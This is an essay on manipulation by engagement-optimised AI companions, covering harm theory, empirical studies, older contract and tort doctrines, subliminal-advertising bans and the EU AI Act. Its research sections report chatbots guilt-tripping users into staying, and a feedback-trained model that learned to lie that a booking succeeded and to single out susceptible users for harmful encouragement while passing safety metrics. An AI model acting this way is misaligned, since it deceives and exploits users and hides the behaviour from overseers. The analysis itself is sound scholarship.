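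Even a permissible ban can be unwise. Edwards notes that people tend to avoid conduct that resembles a crime as well as the crime itself, so companies that feared a vague ban on manipulation might make their chatbots less friendly, which would disappoint users who like them that way. A general ban would also reach deep into private life if Noggle is right that many of the wrongs people commonly do to friends and loved ones are forms of manipulation. In *The Right Not To Be Manipulated*, Sunstein (2025) proposes starting with the most egregious practices because a broader legal right might be vague and cover too much.

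Some arguments for limiting the law to preventing harm are much weaker when the law regulates companies. The philosopher Joseph Raz defended a harm principle partly because criminal penalties invade people's autonomy indiscriminately. That is true of prison, but a company that pays a fine and retrains its chatbot loses very little that resembles personal autonomy.

### Is process harm really harm?

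*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, treats manipulation as a kind of harm in itself. It distinguishes process harm from outcome harm. Process harm is the subversion of someone's ability to deliberate, so manipulation always involves it. Outcome harm occurs only if the manipulation changes what the person believes or does in a way that is against their interests. In their experiments, the researchers use the frequency of manipulative cues in a model's messages as a proxy for process harm, and changes in participants' beliefs and behaviour as a proxy for outcome harm.

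The distinction is useful for testing because, before release, a company can observe a model's behaviour much more reliably than its effects on future users. But it isn't clear that process harm is a harm. A user might see through the guilt trip, laugh and log off on time. The message still contains a manipulative cue, and Akbulut and colleagues hold that attempts at manipulation can harm people regardless of their impact. Yet this user is no worse off than if the app had said good night. If the company wronged them, it did so in the way that the napper wronged the homeowner, and "process harm" is just another name for that wrong.

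The case for calling manipulation a harm in itself is stronger when the tactic succeeds. If people have an interest in governing their own choices, successful manipulation sets back that interest whatever happens next. Sunstein, in *Manipulation, Welfare, and Dignity*, says that we could see dignity as part of welfare or as an independent value. On the first view, an insult to someone's dignity makes their life go worse, so process harm is a harm like any other. On the second, manipulation can be wrong without making anyone's life worse.

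There may be no neutral way to decide whether manipulation is itself a harm. Tahzib's *What Is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle* quotes Raz, who thought that harm is a normative concept that gets its specific meaning from a moral theory. But Duff has argued that the harm principle becomes empty if its defenders redefine harm to include everything they want to ban. Likewise, if every act of manipulation were harmful by definition, a law that banned only harmful manipulation would ban all manipulation.

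Raz's own definition of harm is more demanding. Harming someone means diminishing their prospects by taking away valuable opportunities or the ability to use them. One guilt trip does not do that, but months of them might, if the user eventually found it hard to end a conversation when they wanted to. That would be a real loss even if the user had no diagnosable illness. Because it would be an outcome of the manipulation, researchers would have to look for it in users instead of counting cues in messages.

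### Ten minutes, a million times

Akbulut and colleagues also suggest that low-level harm to individuals may add up to large-scale harm to society. Suppose the app in Case 1 has a million users, and each stays ten minutes longer every day. Over a year, that adds up to about 61 million hours, or nearly 7,000 years.

It would be a mistake to conclude that the app is as bad as a product that kills 87 people a year. The total loss is

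$$\text{total loss} = N \times t \times v$$

where $N$ is the number of users, $t$ is the extra time each one spends, and $v$ is how much worse each extra minute was than what the user would otherwise have done. If users enjoyed the conversation exactly as much as the television they would have watched, $v$ is zero, and so is the total. If they enjoyed it more, the total is a gain. Multiplying by a million makes a loss bigger, but it cannot show that there was a loss to begin with.

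Nobody experiences the total loss of time. Each user loses ten minutes a day, or about 61 hours a year, whereas someone who dies loses everything. This is a good reason to reject the comparison with deaths, but not to ignore the total. A bank clerk who takes one cent from each of a million accounts has stolen $10,000, even though no customer has lost enough to be worth complaining about. Sunstein writes that liars and deceivers are often thieves, who try to take people's time as well as their money. Many trivial losses can therefore add up to serious wrongdoing even if nobody is seriously harmed. In such cases a public regulator has a better reason to act than any single victim has to sue. But the comparison with the clerk assumes that the company had no right to its users' time, so it depends on the earlier argument that manipulation wrongs people.

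An average increase of ten minutes can also hide serious harm. Every user might stay ten minutes longer, or 950,000 users might not change their behaviour while the other 50,000 stay three hours and twenty minutes longer. The average is the same in both cases, but in the second, many people may be losing sleep, work or friendships, which justifies concern without adding up trivial losses. Anyone investigating the company should ask for the distribution as well as the average.

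Benn and Lazar think the most important effects are collective, so adding up individual losses misses them. Their example is the Amazon Prime badge, which may steer each shopper towards a product that suits them, while all the purchases together concentrate power over retail in one company. They use the term "stochastic manipulation" for influence that has a low chance of changing any one person's behaviour but a significant effect on a group. They don't think it gravely wrongs the individuals, but they worry that it lets a few people steer whole populations.

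This gives a different objection to Case 1. By changing how it scores replies, a company can get a million people to spend ten more minutes a day with its AI, and those people have no say. Benn and Lazar think that individuals have no personal claim to a particular distribution of power, so each society has to decide collectively how much of this power companies should have. That could justify regulation without proof that anyone was hurt, but it would not support the argument for banning manipulation as such, which relies on each person's own claim. They also warn against leaving the solution to the platforms, because platforms that chose what was good for users instead of what engaged them would have even more power.

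## Do engagement-optimised systems manipulate people, and how strongly?

Someone who worries about Case 1 may be claiming that companion apps use such tactics, that the tactics change what users do, or that they injure some users. Transcripts can show that a tactic occurs. To show that it changes behaviour, researchers need to compare people exposed to it with similar people who were not, preferably by assigning them at random. To show injury, they need to continue the comparison long enough to measure health or loss. There is good evidence that the tactics occur, some evidence that they change behaviour, and very little on injury.

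### How companion apps answer a goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Users typed a farewell in 11.5% of conversations on Flourish, a wellness app, and 23.2% on Cleverbot, an older chatbot. Farewells were more common in longer conversations.

The researchers then audited six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and announced that it was leaving. They repeated this 200 times per app, and two of them classified the companions' replies. They found six tactics:

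- complaining that the user is leaving too soon
- hinting at something the user will miss
- implying that leaving will hurt the companion
- pressing the user to answer questions
- carrying on as if the user had not said goodbye
- role-playing physical restraint, such as grabbing the user's arm

Five of the six apps used these tactics, in 37.4% of replies on average. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, never used them, so a companion app can evidently operate without them.

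This is strong evidence that the tactics occur in commercial products, and early in a conversation. The exact rate is less certain, partly because the most common tactic was complaining that the user was leaving too soon, and a friend might say "You're leaving already?" without manipulating anyone. On several apps the researchers also tested popular role-play characters, and a character written as possessive may grab the user's arm because the role calls for it. Because GPT-4o played the user, the audit does not show how often real users receive these replies.

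The study also does not show that engagement optimisation produced the tactics. Chai had published its method of choosing replies by how likely the user was to answer, yet it had the lowest rate of these tactics among the five apps. This proves little, because the apps differ in many ways and Chai may have changed its method since 2023. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the tactics came from training or from developers' instructions.

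### What a model can learn from users' reactions

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on user feedback can produce manipulation. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers retrained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations, repeated this with new conversations, and then compared the result with the original model.

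In one setting, users asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users could not see the error and gave bad ratings when the model admitted it, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, modelled on therapy, users wanted support for things like drug use or theft and rewarded the model for giving it, so it learned to encourage them. The model learned these behaviours within a few rounds of training.

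In a further test, only 2% of the simulated therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify these users and give them that encouragement, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. The users' descriptions offered clues by implying that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot, but Williams and colleagues report that the result held even when the descriptions did not call them gullible.

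A company that looked only at average use could easily miss this kind of targeting, and standard safety tests may not detect it either. Scores for flattery and toxic language often barely changed after training, and they did not change at all in the version with 2% susceptible users.

The researchers also tried to prevent the harmful behaviour. Adding safety examples did little, even when these made up three-quarters of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the data worked better, but not reliably. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying about the booking but began talking users out of travelling. A company that removes one tactic therefore still has to check whether another has replaced it.

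The study's main weakness is that the researchers designed the simulated users, and so decided what they would reward. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), a later study of models that compete for simulated audiences, suggests that real people might be harder to exploit, because they can draw on outside knowledge and penalise invented claims. It leaves training on real feedback to future work. This protection would probably vary by tactic, because a traveller will eventually discover that there is no booking, while a lonely user has no similar way to discover that an app's claim to miss them is false.

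In April 2025, five months after Williams and colleagues published their results, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users. The episode is a partial test of those results with real customers and a much more capable model. OpenAI suspected that users' ratings had contributed to the flattery, which supports the general mechanism. But the company described an overall change in tone, which is very different from singling out a susceptible 2% of users.

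### Staying after saying goodbye

To test whether farewell tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults talk to a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five tactics from the audit, assigned at random. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 adults read a short farewell exchange from a fictional company's app and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using the app.

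| Companion's reply | Average time stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Says it has "one more thing" to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains that it got no answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

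All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral farewell. The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, refers to the number of messages. Time rose about sixfold at most, which amounts to 82 seconds. The plea closest to the guilt trip in Case 1, "I exist solely for you", added 26 seconds, far less than the ten minutes a day in that example.

People do not seem to have stayed for fun, since enjoyment did not explain the effect of any tactic. Curiosity explained much of the effect of "one more thing", while anger led people to send more messages, often to object. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had replied to a manipulative farewell. In about three-quarters, the person repeated that they were leaving. Many did so politely, including one who told the companion, "You take care of yourself too". This is fairly good evidence that the tactics worked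 against people's intentions.

Guilt did not explain the effect of any tactic either. That may be because participants had known the companion for only 15 minutes, and guilt usually depends on a closer relationship. Someone who has confided in an app for months might feel much guiltier, or might have learned to ignore its pleas. In a third experiment, with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" tactic worked equally well after five minutes and after fifteen, but the experiment did not test relationships lasting months.

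The experiments also don't establish how much of the effect is due to manipulation. The neutral farewell closed the conversation, while each tactic gave the user something to respond to. An honest, friendly question might also have kept people talking for a while. A comparison group that received such a question would have shown how much the manipulation added.

The last column of the table shows that clinging and coercive messages made people want to quit, but "one more thing", which kept people longest, did not. Participants still rated it as more manipulative than the neutral farewell, so they noticed something but apparently did not mind much. Market pressure may therefore push companies to drop the crudest tactics and keep the most effective one. A regulator who waited for complaints would probably hear about the coercive messages first.

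Meta's tests of its character chatbots show that engagement optimisation also changes behaviour outside the laboratory. Nie and colleagues typically gave the new version to a random 10% of users and compared them with another 10% over seven days. They had chosen some of the training examples using a model that predicted whether a user would reply within ten minutes, a signal close to the one in Case 1. But the main features the team tracked in replies, such as length, emojis and preachiness, did not include pressure to stay, so the increases in use might have come from better jokes rather than pressure.

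No single study shows that optimising for engagement produces manipulation that works on real people. Meta optimised for engagement and measured real users' behaviour, but did not measure manipulation. Williams and colleagues showed that training can produce manipulation, but only with simulated users. De Freitas and colleagues showed that manipulative messages keep real people talking, but they chose the messages themselves. Together, these studies make such an effect plausible but do not show it directly.

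### Changing people's minds

A system could also influence what users believe or buy. Akbulut and colleagues studied this in nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave their view on a public policy, a choice of investments or a choice of food supplements. Some then discussed the topic with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to push them towards one side. In one version it also had instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or fear, and in the other it had instructions not to deceive anyone. A comparison group read cards that favoured one side. Afterwards, participants could act on their views, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

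In the policy experiments, another AI model searched Gemini's replies for manipulative cues. It found them in 30.3% of replies when Gemini was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when Gemini was given only the secret goal. So a model with a goal can use manipulative tactics without being told to.

More manipulation did not reliably produce more influence. On policy, both versions of the chatbot were more persuasive than the cards, but the two versions did not differ significantly from each other. Instructions to manipulate did make a difference on a few measures, such as how many people reversed their choice of supplement. The chatbot was most effective on investments and least on supplements. People moved less towards the chatbot's side in conversations that contained appeals to guilt or fear. This is only a correlation, and the model may have used these appeals more with people who were already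 resisting.

These results count against using the number of manipulative cues as a measure of harm. They are also weaker evidence about manipulation than the study's size suggests, because no group talked to a chatbot without a secret goal. The comparison with the cards therefore mixes the effect of manipulation with the effect of talking something through.

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested whether showing users a chatbot's tactics changes how far it sways them. They had 488 Americans ask for advice from a chatbot that secretly steered them towards a harmful belief, for example that they should take bigger financial risks. Half saw only the chat, while the others also saw a warning after the third reply, followed by labels naming the chatbot's tactics and possible motives. On a 100-point scale, beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's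 goal without the warning and labels, and 3.3 points with them.

That difference suggests that much of the influence depended on people not recognising it, which fits the view that manipulation works by being hidden. But the labels may also have made people distrust good arguments along with bad ones. The study had no group that talked to an honest chatbot, and it measured beliefs straight after a conversation on a topic participants had been relatively unsure about.

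The labels were also unusually accurate, because they came from the chatbot's own plan for each reply. When two of the researchers labelled 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with them at all. Regulators who tried to identify manipulation from transcripts would face the same difficulty. But the two people who classified farewells for De Freitas and colleagues agreed almost perfectly, which suggests that a rule about farewells would be much easier to enforce than a rule about manipulation in general.

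### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In most of these experiments, researchers had people discuss the subject they wanted to influence. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to ordinary use. They built a general-purpose chatbot, let people use it for four weeks, then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for another eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used the normal chatbot, and at the end one of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

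Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for the policy by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7. The open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive three-question scale, the effect was 0.034 standard deviations for covert persuasion and 0.36 for the open conversation.

The covert chatbot had few opportunities to persuade. It raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject, even though the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to create openings. When the chatbot did raise it, it typically spent about 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Rarity doesn't fully explain the weak effect, because even among people who received the message, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. Timing may also have exaggerated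 the difference between the covert and open effects, since the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards.

Covert influence is not always weak. In an earlier part of the same project, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot. For some participants, it had secret instructions to be positive about social media, and for others it gave a balanced view. The slanted version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later. This is one of the few comparisons between a slanted chatbot and a balanced one, and it suggests that covert slant can work if people are already discussing the subject.

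This helps explain why the results of Velez and colleagues look so different from those of Smith and colleagues. The open conversation about basic income moved people by about half a point on a five-point scale, or roughly 12 points out of 100. Smith and colleagues found a shift of 15 points when the chatbot's motive was hidden. The measures are not strictly comparable, but both studies found large shifts after a sustained conversation on the subject. Whether the chatbot was open about its aim may matter less than whether the user spent ten minutes discussing the question.

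A chatbot that openly gives someone arguments may be persuading rather than manipulating them, so the large effect of the open conversation is not evidence of strong manipulation. The most powerful influence in the study may therefore be the kind that people have least reason to object to, and a law that targets only hidden influence would not restrict it.

The eight-week result is less reassuring for companion apps than it looks, because a chatbot has to wait for a chance to bring up basic income but can try to delay a goodbye whenever a user says one. Users said goodbye in between a ninth and a quarter of the conversations that De Freitas and colleagues examined. People in the covert persuasion group were also slightly less willing to keep using the chatbot, although they used it about as much during the study. Optimising for engagement would tend to remove covert persuasion if it drives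 users away, but would tend to keep delaying goodbyes if that makes users stay.

Velez and colleagues instructed their chatbot to disagree with users, whereas the model Williams and colleagues trained on simulated feedback learned to agree strongly with whatever political view the user already held. An engagement-optimised chatbot may therefore be more likely to harden opinions than to reverse them, and an experiment that measures only reversals would miss this.

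### From influence to injury

None of these experiments shows that a tactic made anyone ill, dependent or poorer in any serious way. Akbulut and colleagues explain that they measured small choices because researchers cannot ethically cause participants real harm. De Freitas and colleagues call for research on how repeated exposure affects well-being, especially among adolescents and people who rely on an AI companion for emotional support.

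Research on companions in general has found benefits. De Freitas and colleagues say their earlier work showed that talking to an AI companion can relieve loneliness because people feel heard. In one of those studies, 314 people talked to a GPT-4-based companion for 15 minutes a day over a week. These benefits are a reason to be careful about rules that would make companions colder, but they do not show that guilt trips are harmless. A week is also too short to rule out dependence, which could develop even while a companion relieves loneliness.

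Bengio and colleagues describe a general "evidence dilemma" in AI policy: governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while governments that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. Here the dilemma is partly a matter of numbers. Suppose 2% of users would become depressed over some period anyway, and a tactic raises that to 2.2%. To have a good chance of detecting the difference, an experiment needs roughly

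$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2} = \frac{16 \times 0.02 \times 0.98}{0.002^2} \approx 78{,}000$$

people in each group, where $p$ is the usual rate and $d$ is the increase. The farewell experiment had about 200 in each. If 2% of people are especially susceptible, as in the simulation by Williams and colleagues, a group of that size would contain about four of them.

A company can run much larger experiments. If it had a million users and tested new versions as Meta did, each group would have 100,000 people. It would have to follow them for months instead of seven days, and ask about sleep, loneliness and health as well as counting messages. It could do this without exposing anyone to a new risk, by removing the guilt trips for a random tenth of its users and seeing whether they fared better than the rest.

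## How did contract and tort law treat hidden pressure before AI?

Courts dealt with hidden pressure long before anyone could measure its effects in an experiment. Victims could usually undo an agreement or gift that someone had obtained from them improperly, and they could claim damages from someone who had injured them. English judges developed most of these rules, and American states have their own versions.

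### Getting out of a bargain

Deceit, which American lawyers usually call fraud, covers lies. The claimant must show that the defendant made a false statement of fact, either knowing that it was false or not caring whether it was true, and meant the claimant to act on it. The claimant must also have relied on it and lost something as a result. In the leading English case, *Derry v Peek* (1889), a tramway company's prospectus said that it had the right to use steam power. The company still needed official consent, which it mostly failed to get. Sir Henry Peek had relied on the prospectus when he bought shares, but he lost his case because the directors had honestly believed what they wrote. A successful claimant can recover damages and usually cancel the contract.

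English courts can set aside a transaction for undue influence, even if nobody lied, when it would be unfair to treat a person's consent as an expression of their free will. Lord Nicholls explained the modern rules in the House of Lords' *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), a group of appeals that mostly concerned wives who had offered their homes as security for their husbands' debts. One form of undue influence is overt pressure, such as an unlawful threat. The other arises when someone gains influence over another person through their relationship and takes unfair advantage of it. For this second form, the claimant does not have to point to a specific act of persuasion.

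Undue influence within a relationship is hard to prove, so judges can infer it. The claimant normally has to show that they placed trust and confidence in the other party, and that the transaction calls for an explanation. If the other party can't explain it satisfactorily, the court can conclude that they abused their influence. In some relationships, such as solicitor and client or doctor and patient, the claimant does not have to prove the trust. The transaction must still call for an explanation, since Lord Nicholls thought it would be absurd to be suspicious of every birthday present. American courts follow a similar pattern in inheritance disputes. According to the ACTEC Foundation's *The New Undue Influence*, most states infer undue influence from a confidential relationship combined with suspicious circumstances.

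The classic case is *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), in which a woman joined a religious sisterhood and gave its head almost all her property. The Court of Appeal held that the gifts were open to challenge, even though nobody suggested that the head had kept the money for herself. The woman lost only because she waited years after leaving before asking for anything back.

Undue influence is the closest that older private law comes to recognising process harm. The House of Lords confirmed that the claimant does not have to show that the transaction was bad, although people rarely sue over one that turned out well. Causation is also easier to prove than in negligence. A case note, *Undue Influence* (2002), reports that the English Court of Appeal did not require a claimant to prove that she would have refused without the influence.

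Under the doctrine of unconscionability, a court can refuse to enforce all or part of a contract that is too unfair. In *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture* (1965), a Washington store sold household goods on credit, under a contract that let it take back everything a customer had bought if they missed payments on any one item. Ora Lee Williams fell behind after buying a stereo, and the store tried to repossess goods she had been paying off for years. The appeals court said that a contract is unconscionable if one side had no meaningful choice and the terms unreasonably favour the other side, and it sent the case back for a judge to apply that test. Courts usually require some unfairness in the terms as well as in how the parties reached them, so manipulating someone into a fair contract would rarely be enough to make it unconscionable.

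### Paying for an injury

In *Wilkinson v Downton* (1897), a man told a pub landlord's wife, as a joke, that her husband had broken both legs in an accident. She suffered a violent shock and was ill for weeks. The court treated the train fares she had paid to have her husband fetched, which came to less than two shillings, as an ordinary loss from deceit. Her illness fitted deceit less easily, because she had not chosen to become ill in reliance on what he said. The judge awarded her £100 for it on the separate ground that the man had deliberately done something likely to cause physical harm.

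American courts later developed a broader tort, the intentional infliction of emotional distress through extreme and outrageous conduct. Despite its name, it also covers reckless conduct, and in either case the victim must suffer severe distress. Insults and ordinary unkindness are not enough, but conduct can become outrageous because the defendant knows that the victim is especially vulnerable. The usual remedy is damages.

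A negligence claim requires injury. *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932) established that manufacturers owe a duty of care to consumers. The woman who brought the case said she had fallen ill after drinking ginger beer with a decomposed snail in it, and her claim did not depend on whether the manufacturer had interfered with her judgement.

Battery claims also usually involve physical injury, but they do not require it. Battery covers intentional contact that is harmful or offensive and that the victim did not consent to. In *Mohr v. Williams* (1905), a patient in Minnesota agreed to an operation on her right ear. Once she was unconscious, the surgeon decided that her left ear was worse and operated on that instead. The operation was skilful and successful, but the court held that it could still be a battery. The law therefore protects a person's body from some unwanted interference even when the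 interference benefits them, but it has no general equivalent for a person's mind.

Courts have a practical reason for usually cancelling the transaction when a choice was subverted and awarding damages when someone was injured. When a court cancels a sale, the buyer returns the goods and the seller returns the money, so nobody has to work out how much worse off the buyer was. To award damages, a court needs a loss to measure. This is why a claimant can establish undue influence without proving disadvantage but must prove a loss for deceit, which can lead to damages.

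### Can a user place trust in software?

A companion app is designed to create the kind of relationship that makes judges suspicious when it forms between people. Paterson and Bant (2026) point out in *The undue influence of AI assistants, agents and companions* that courts have generally applied undue influence to humans, whereas an AI system is not sentient and serves purposes that humans have defined. Neither fact seems to rule out a claim, because the test is whether the claimant trusted or depended on the other party enough. Someone who confides in an app every night might well meet that test, even if the app cannot care about them.

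It is less obvious who holds the influence. The app cannot own property or defend a lawsuit, so the claim would have to be against the company. The company could reply that the user trusted a character in the app and barely thought about the business behind it. But the company created the character, controls how it speaks and receives the money. Marks, in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (2026), argues that an AI system can itself create a relationship of trust through what it tells users, and that whoever deployed it bears the legal responsibility.

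Under English law, a party can already lose the benefit of a transaction because someone else unduly influenced the person who entered it. In the UK Supreme Court's *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank Plc* (2025), a woman who had been emotionally vulnerable when she met her partner joined him in a £384,000 mortgage, about £39,500 of which was to pay off his car loan and credit card. The trial judge found that he had unduly influenced her. The Supreme Court rejected the bank's argument that it had no reason to suspect this. If a bank can see that more than a trivial part of a joint loan will pay one borrower's debts, it must take set steps to make sure the other borrower understands the risk. If it doesn't, it can lose its rights against the other borrower.

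The bank had not influenced anyone, so a company whose own app does the influencing should be in a weaker position. The ruling is also a useful model because it depends on something a bank can see in the paperwork, so the bank does not have to judge how healthy a couple's relationship is. A similar rule could require a company to take precautions whenever its companion character asks for money, without anyone having to decide whether a particular user trusted the character too much.

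Marks goes further and proposes treating some companies as fiduciaries, who would have to put the user's interests first. This would bar them from exploiting emotional reliance, and they could not use their terms of service to avoid the duty. Whether a company owed the duty would depend on how it markets its system, how the system presents itself and how people use it. Marks thinks courts could do this without new legislation. Huntington, in *AI Companions and Family Law*, also treats companions as a source of emotional relationships, but according to Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment*, Huntington wants the law on defective products to take account of those relationships. Undue influence would help a user who had paid for something, fiduciary duties could restrain the company throughout the relationship, and product claims would still usually depend on an injury.

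### The four cases under the older rules

Case 2, in which guilt trips lead a user to buy a subscription, fits undue influence best. An ordinary subscription, like a birthday present, does not call for an explanation, so the user would probably have to prove the pressure directly, and the transcripts would help. If the user succeeded, they could seek their money back without showing that the subscription was poor value. The burden would be more likely to shift to the company if the user had spent their life savings on virtual gifts.

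The user could also sue for deceit, since an app's message that it is lonely is presumably a false statement. But no employee chose the tactic, so the user would have to show that someone responsible at the company knew about such messages or was reckless about whether they were true. Damages would also be small if the subscription was worth its price.

The depressed user in Case 3 needs damages, because cancelling the subscription would not treat their depression. To claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, they would have to show that the company at least knew of a serious risk and disregarded it, and that sending guilt-inducing messages for months was outrageous. Evidence that the company knew this user was vulnerable would help. A negligence claim does not require outrageous conduct, but the user would still have to prove that the app caused the depression. The wrong dose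 of medicine in Case 4 calls for a negligence or product liability claim. Undue influence would not help, and deceit would fail unless someone knew the dose was wrong or did not care whether it was right.

These rules do not cover Case 1. The user gives the app ten extra minutes a day and pays nothing, so there is no purchase to cancel. Even if a court cancelled the user's agreement with the company, it could not return the time. There is also no injury to compensate. False imprisonment comes closest to treating lost time as a wrong in itself, but it requires the victim to be completely confined, and this user can close the app.

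A court could instead look at what the company gained. In *O'Sullivan v Management Agency* (1985), the English Court of Appeal set aside a young singer's contracts for undue influence and made his managers hand over profits, minus a reasonable payment for their work. Suppose the app's maker earns five cents an hour from the sixty extra hours a user spends on it in a year. It would owe that user $3, too little to sue for, although the total for a million users would be $3 million. The user would also have to persuade a court that staying in a conversation is enough like entering a transaction for the same rules to apply.

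### Banning subliminal advertising

Broadcasting regulators, by contrast, banned subliminal messages without waiting for them to harm anyone. In 1957 the American market researcher James Vicary announced that messages too faint for cinema audiences to notice had increased snack sales. Schiller quotes 1981 testimony that put the claimed increases at 57% for popcorn and 18% for Coca-Cola. *Subliminal Perception and the First Amendment* (Silverglate, 1990) describes public outrage, although no other evidence supported Vicary's figures.

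Britain banned subliminal techniques from commercial television in 1963. Dirty Feed's *Freeze-Frame Gonna Drive You Insane, Part Two* (2023) reproduces the version of the ban in force from 1964. The ban covered brief images "or any other means" of influencing an audience "without their being aware, or fully aware" of it, and did not mention harm or whether the influence worked. Ofcom's *Section two*, part of the current British broadcasting code, contains a very similar rule. The EU's *Audiovisual Media Services Directive* (2010), which is still in force, is narrower and requires member states to keep subliminal techniques out of audiovisual advertising and other commercial communications.

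In the United States, bills against subliminal messages were introduced in 1958 and 1959 but never got out of committee. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, opposed such messages as a matter of policy. Its manual for broadcasters, quoted on a University of Michigan website, says that they are contrary to a station's public-interest obligations "regardless of whether" they are effective, because they are intended to deceive. In 2000, after the word "RATS" flashed in a Republican campaign advertisement, the FCC did not need evidence that any voter had changed their mind before it wrote to 217 television stations asking whether they had known about it.

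Evidence that the technique works has always been weak. Silverglate cites research reporting strong effects on behaviour, but Crikey's *Back to the 50s* (2008), an opinion piece, says that four decades of studies repeatedly found no measurable effect on consumers. Bermúdez and colleagues describe more recent research that found brief effects, which seem to depend on what people already intend to do. Legislators could ban the technique anyway because broadcasters lost very little by giving it up. A ban on emotional messages from chatbots would be a greater loss, since many users want them.

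Even this ban was hard to apply. In 1970 a Labour Party broadcast showed the words "Labour tomorrow" several times, sometimes for a single frame, which lasted a twenty-fifth of a second. According to Dirty Feed, the party said it thought the limit for subliminal messages was a fiftieth of a second. On that view, no message on film could be subliminal on British television, because even one frame lasted longer than that. The head of an advertising institute replied that viewers could not see anything shorter than about an eighth of a second. The campaigner Ross McWhirter asked the Court of Appeal for an order to stop any such messages in the next broadcast. The judges assumed that the regulator would obey the law and did not decide whether the first broadcast had broken it.

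A British broadcaster could have broken the rules just by airing a subliminal message, but people who sued over one had to prove that it caused harm. The Village Voice's *The Sad, Strange Tale of Judas Priest* (2020) describes a product liability suit against the band and its record company, CBS. Two young men in Nevada had shot themselves in 1985, and one died at once and the other three years later. Their families alleged that the words "do it" were hidden in a Judas Priest song. The judge was willing to treat hidden messages as outside the protection of free speech, but he found for the band in 1990. According to the University of Michigan site, he held that the research did not show that subliminal messages could lead to conduct of this magnitude.

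The definition of "subliminal" limits these bans as well. In *Waller v. Osbourne* (1991), another family blamed a song for their son's suicide, but their experts could point only to garbled lyrics. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Georgia ruled that words a listener can hear at all are not subliminal, even if nobody can make them out. By that standard, a guilt trip on a phone screen isn't subliminal either. Cohen (2023) points out in *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence* that the intention behind a message can be hidden even if its content is not, which is true of the companion app's guilt trips. The British wording might cover that, because a user who does not know why the app says it is lonely is arguably not "fully aware", but the rule applies only to broadcasters. A ban limited to "subliminal techniques", a phrase the EU later reused in its AI Act, would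 probably not cover these guilt trips.

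## What does the EU AI Act prohibit, and why does it still require harm?

The EU's AI Act covers more techniques than the old broadcasting bans, but unlike them it requires harm. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits subliminal, manipulative and deceptive techniques that cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. Article 5(1)(b) covers the exploitation of people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability or social or economic situation. The Act became law in 2024, and Article 5, its list of prohibited practices, has applied since 2 February 2025.

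The most detailed guide to both is the *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), published by the European Commission, the EU's executive body. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but regulators and courts are likely to take them seriously.

A practice breaks Article 5(1)(a) only if all of the following are true:

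- Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
- The technique aims to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect. This means appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to that person, another person or a group, or is reasonably likely to.

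The Commission also requires a plausible causal link from the technique, through the distorted behaviour, to the harm.

### Which techniques count?

The Commission reads "subliminal" broadly, to cover any technique that can influence people who remain unaware of the influence, how it works or its effects on their decisions and opinions. Most of its examples are traditional, such as images that flash by too quickly to notice, but one is a system that alters users' sense of time, making them impatient and dependent. On this reading, a guilt trip might be subliminal even though users can read every word, because they do not know that the app sends it to keep them talking.

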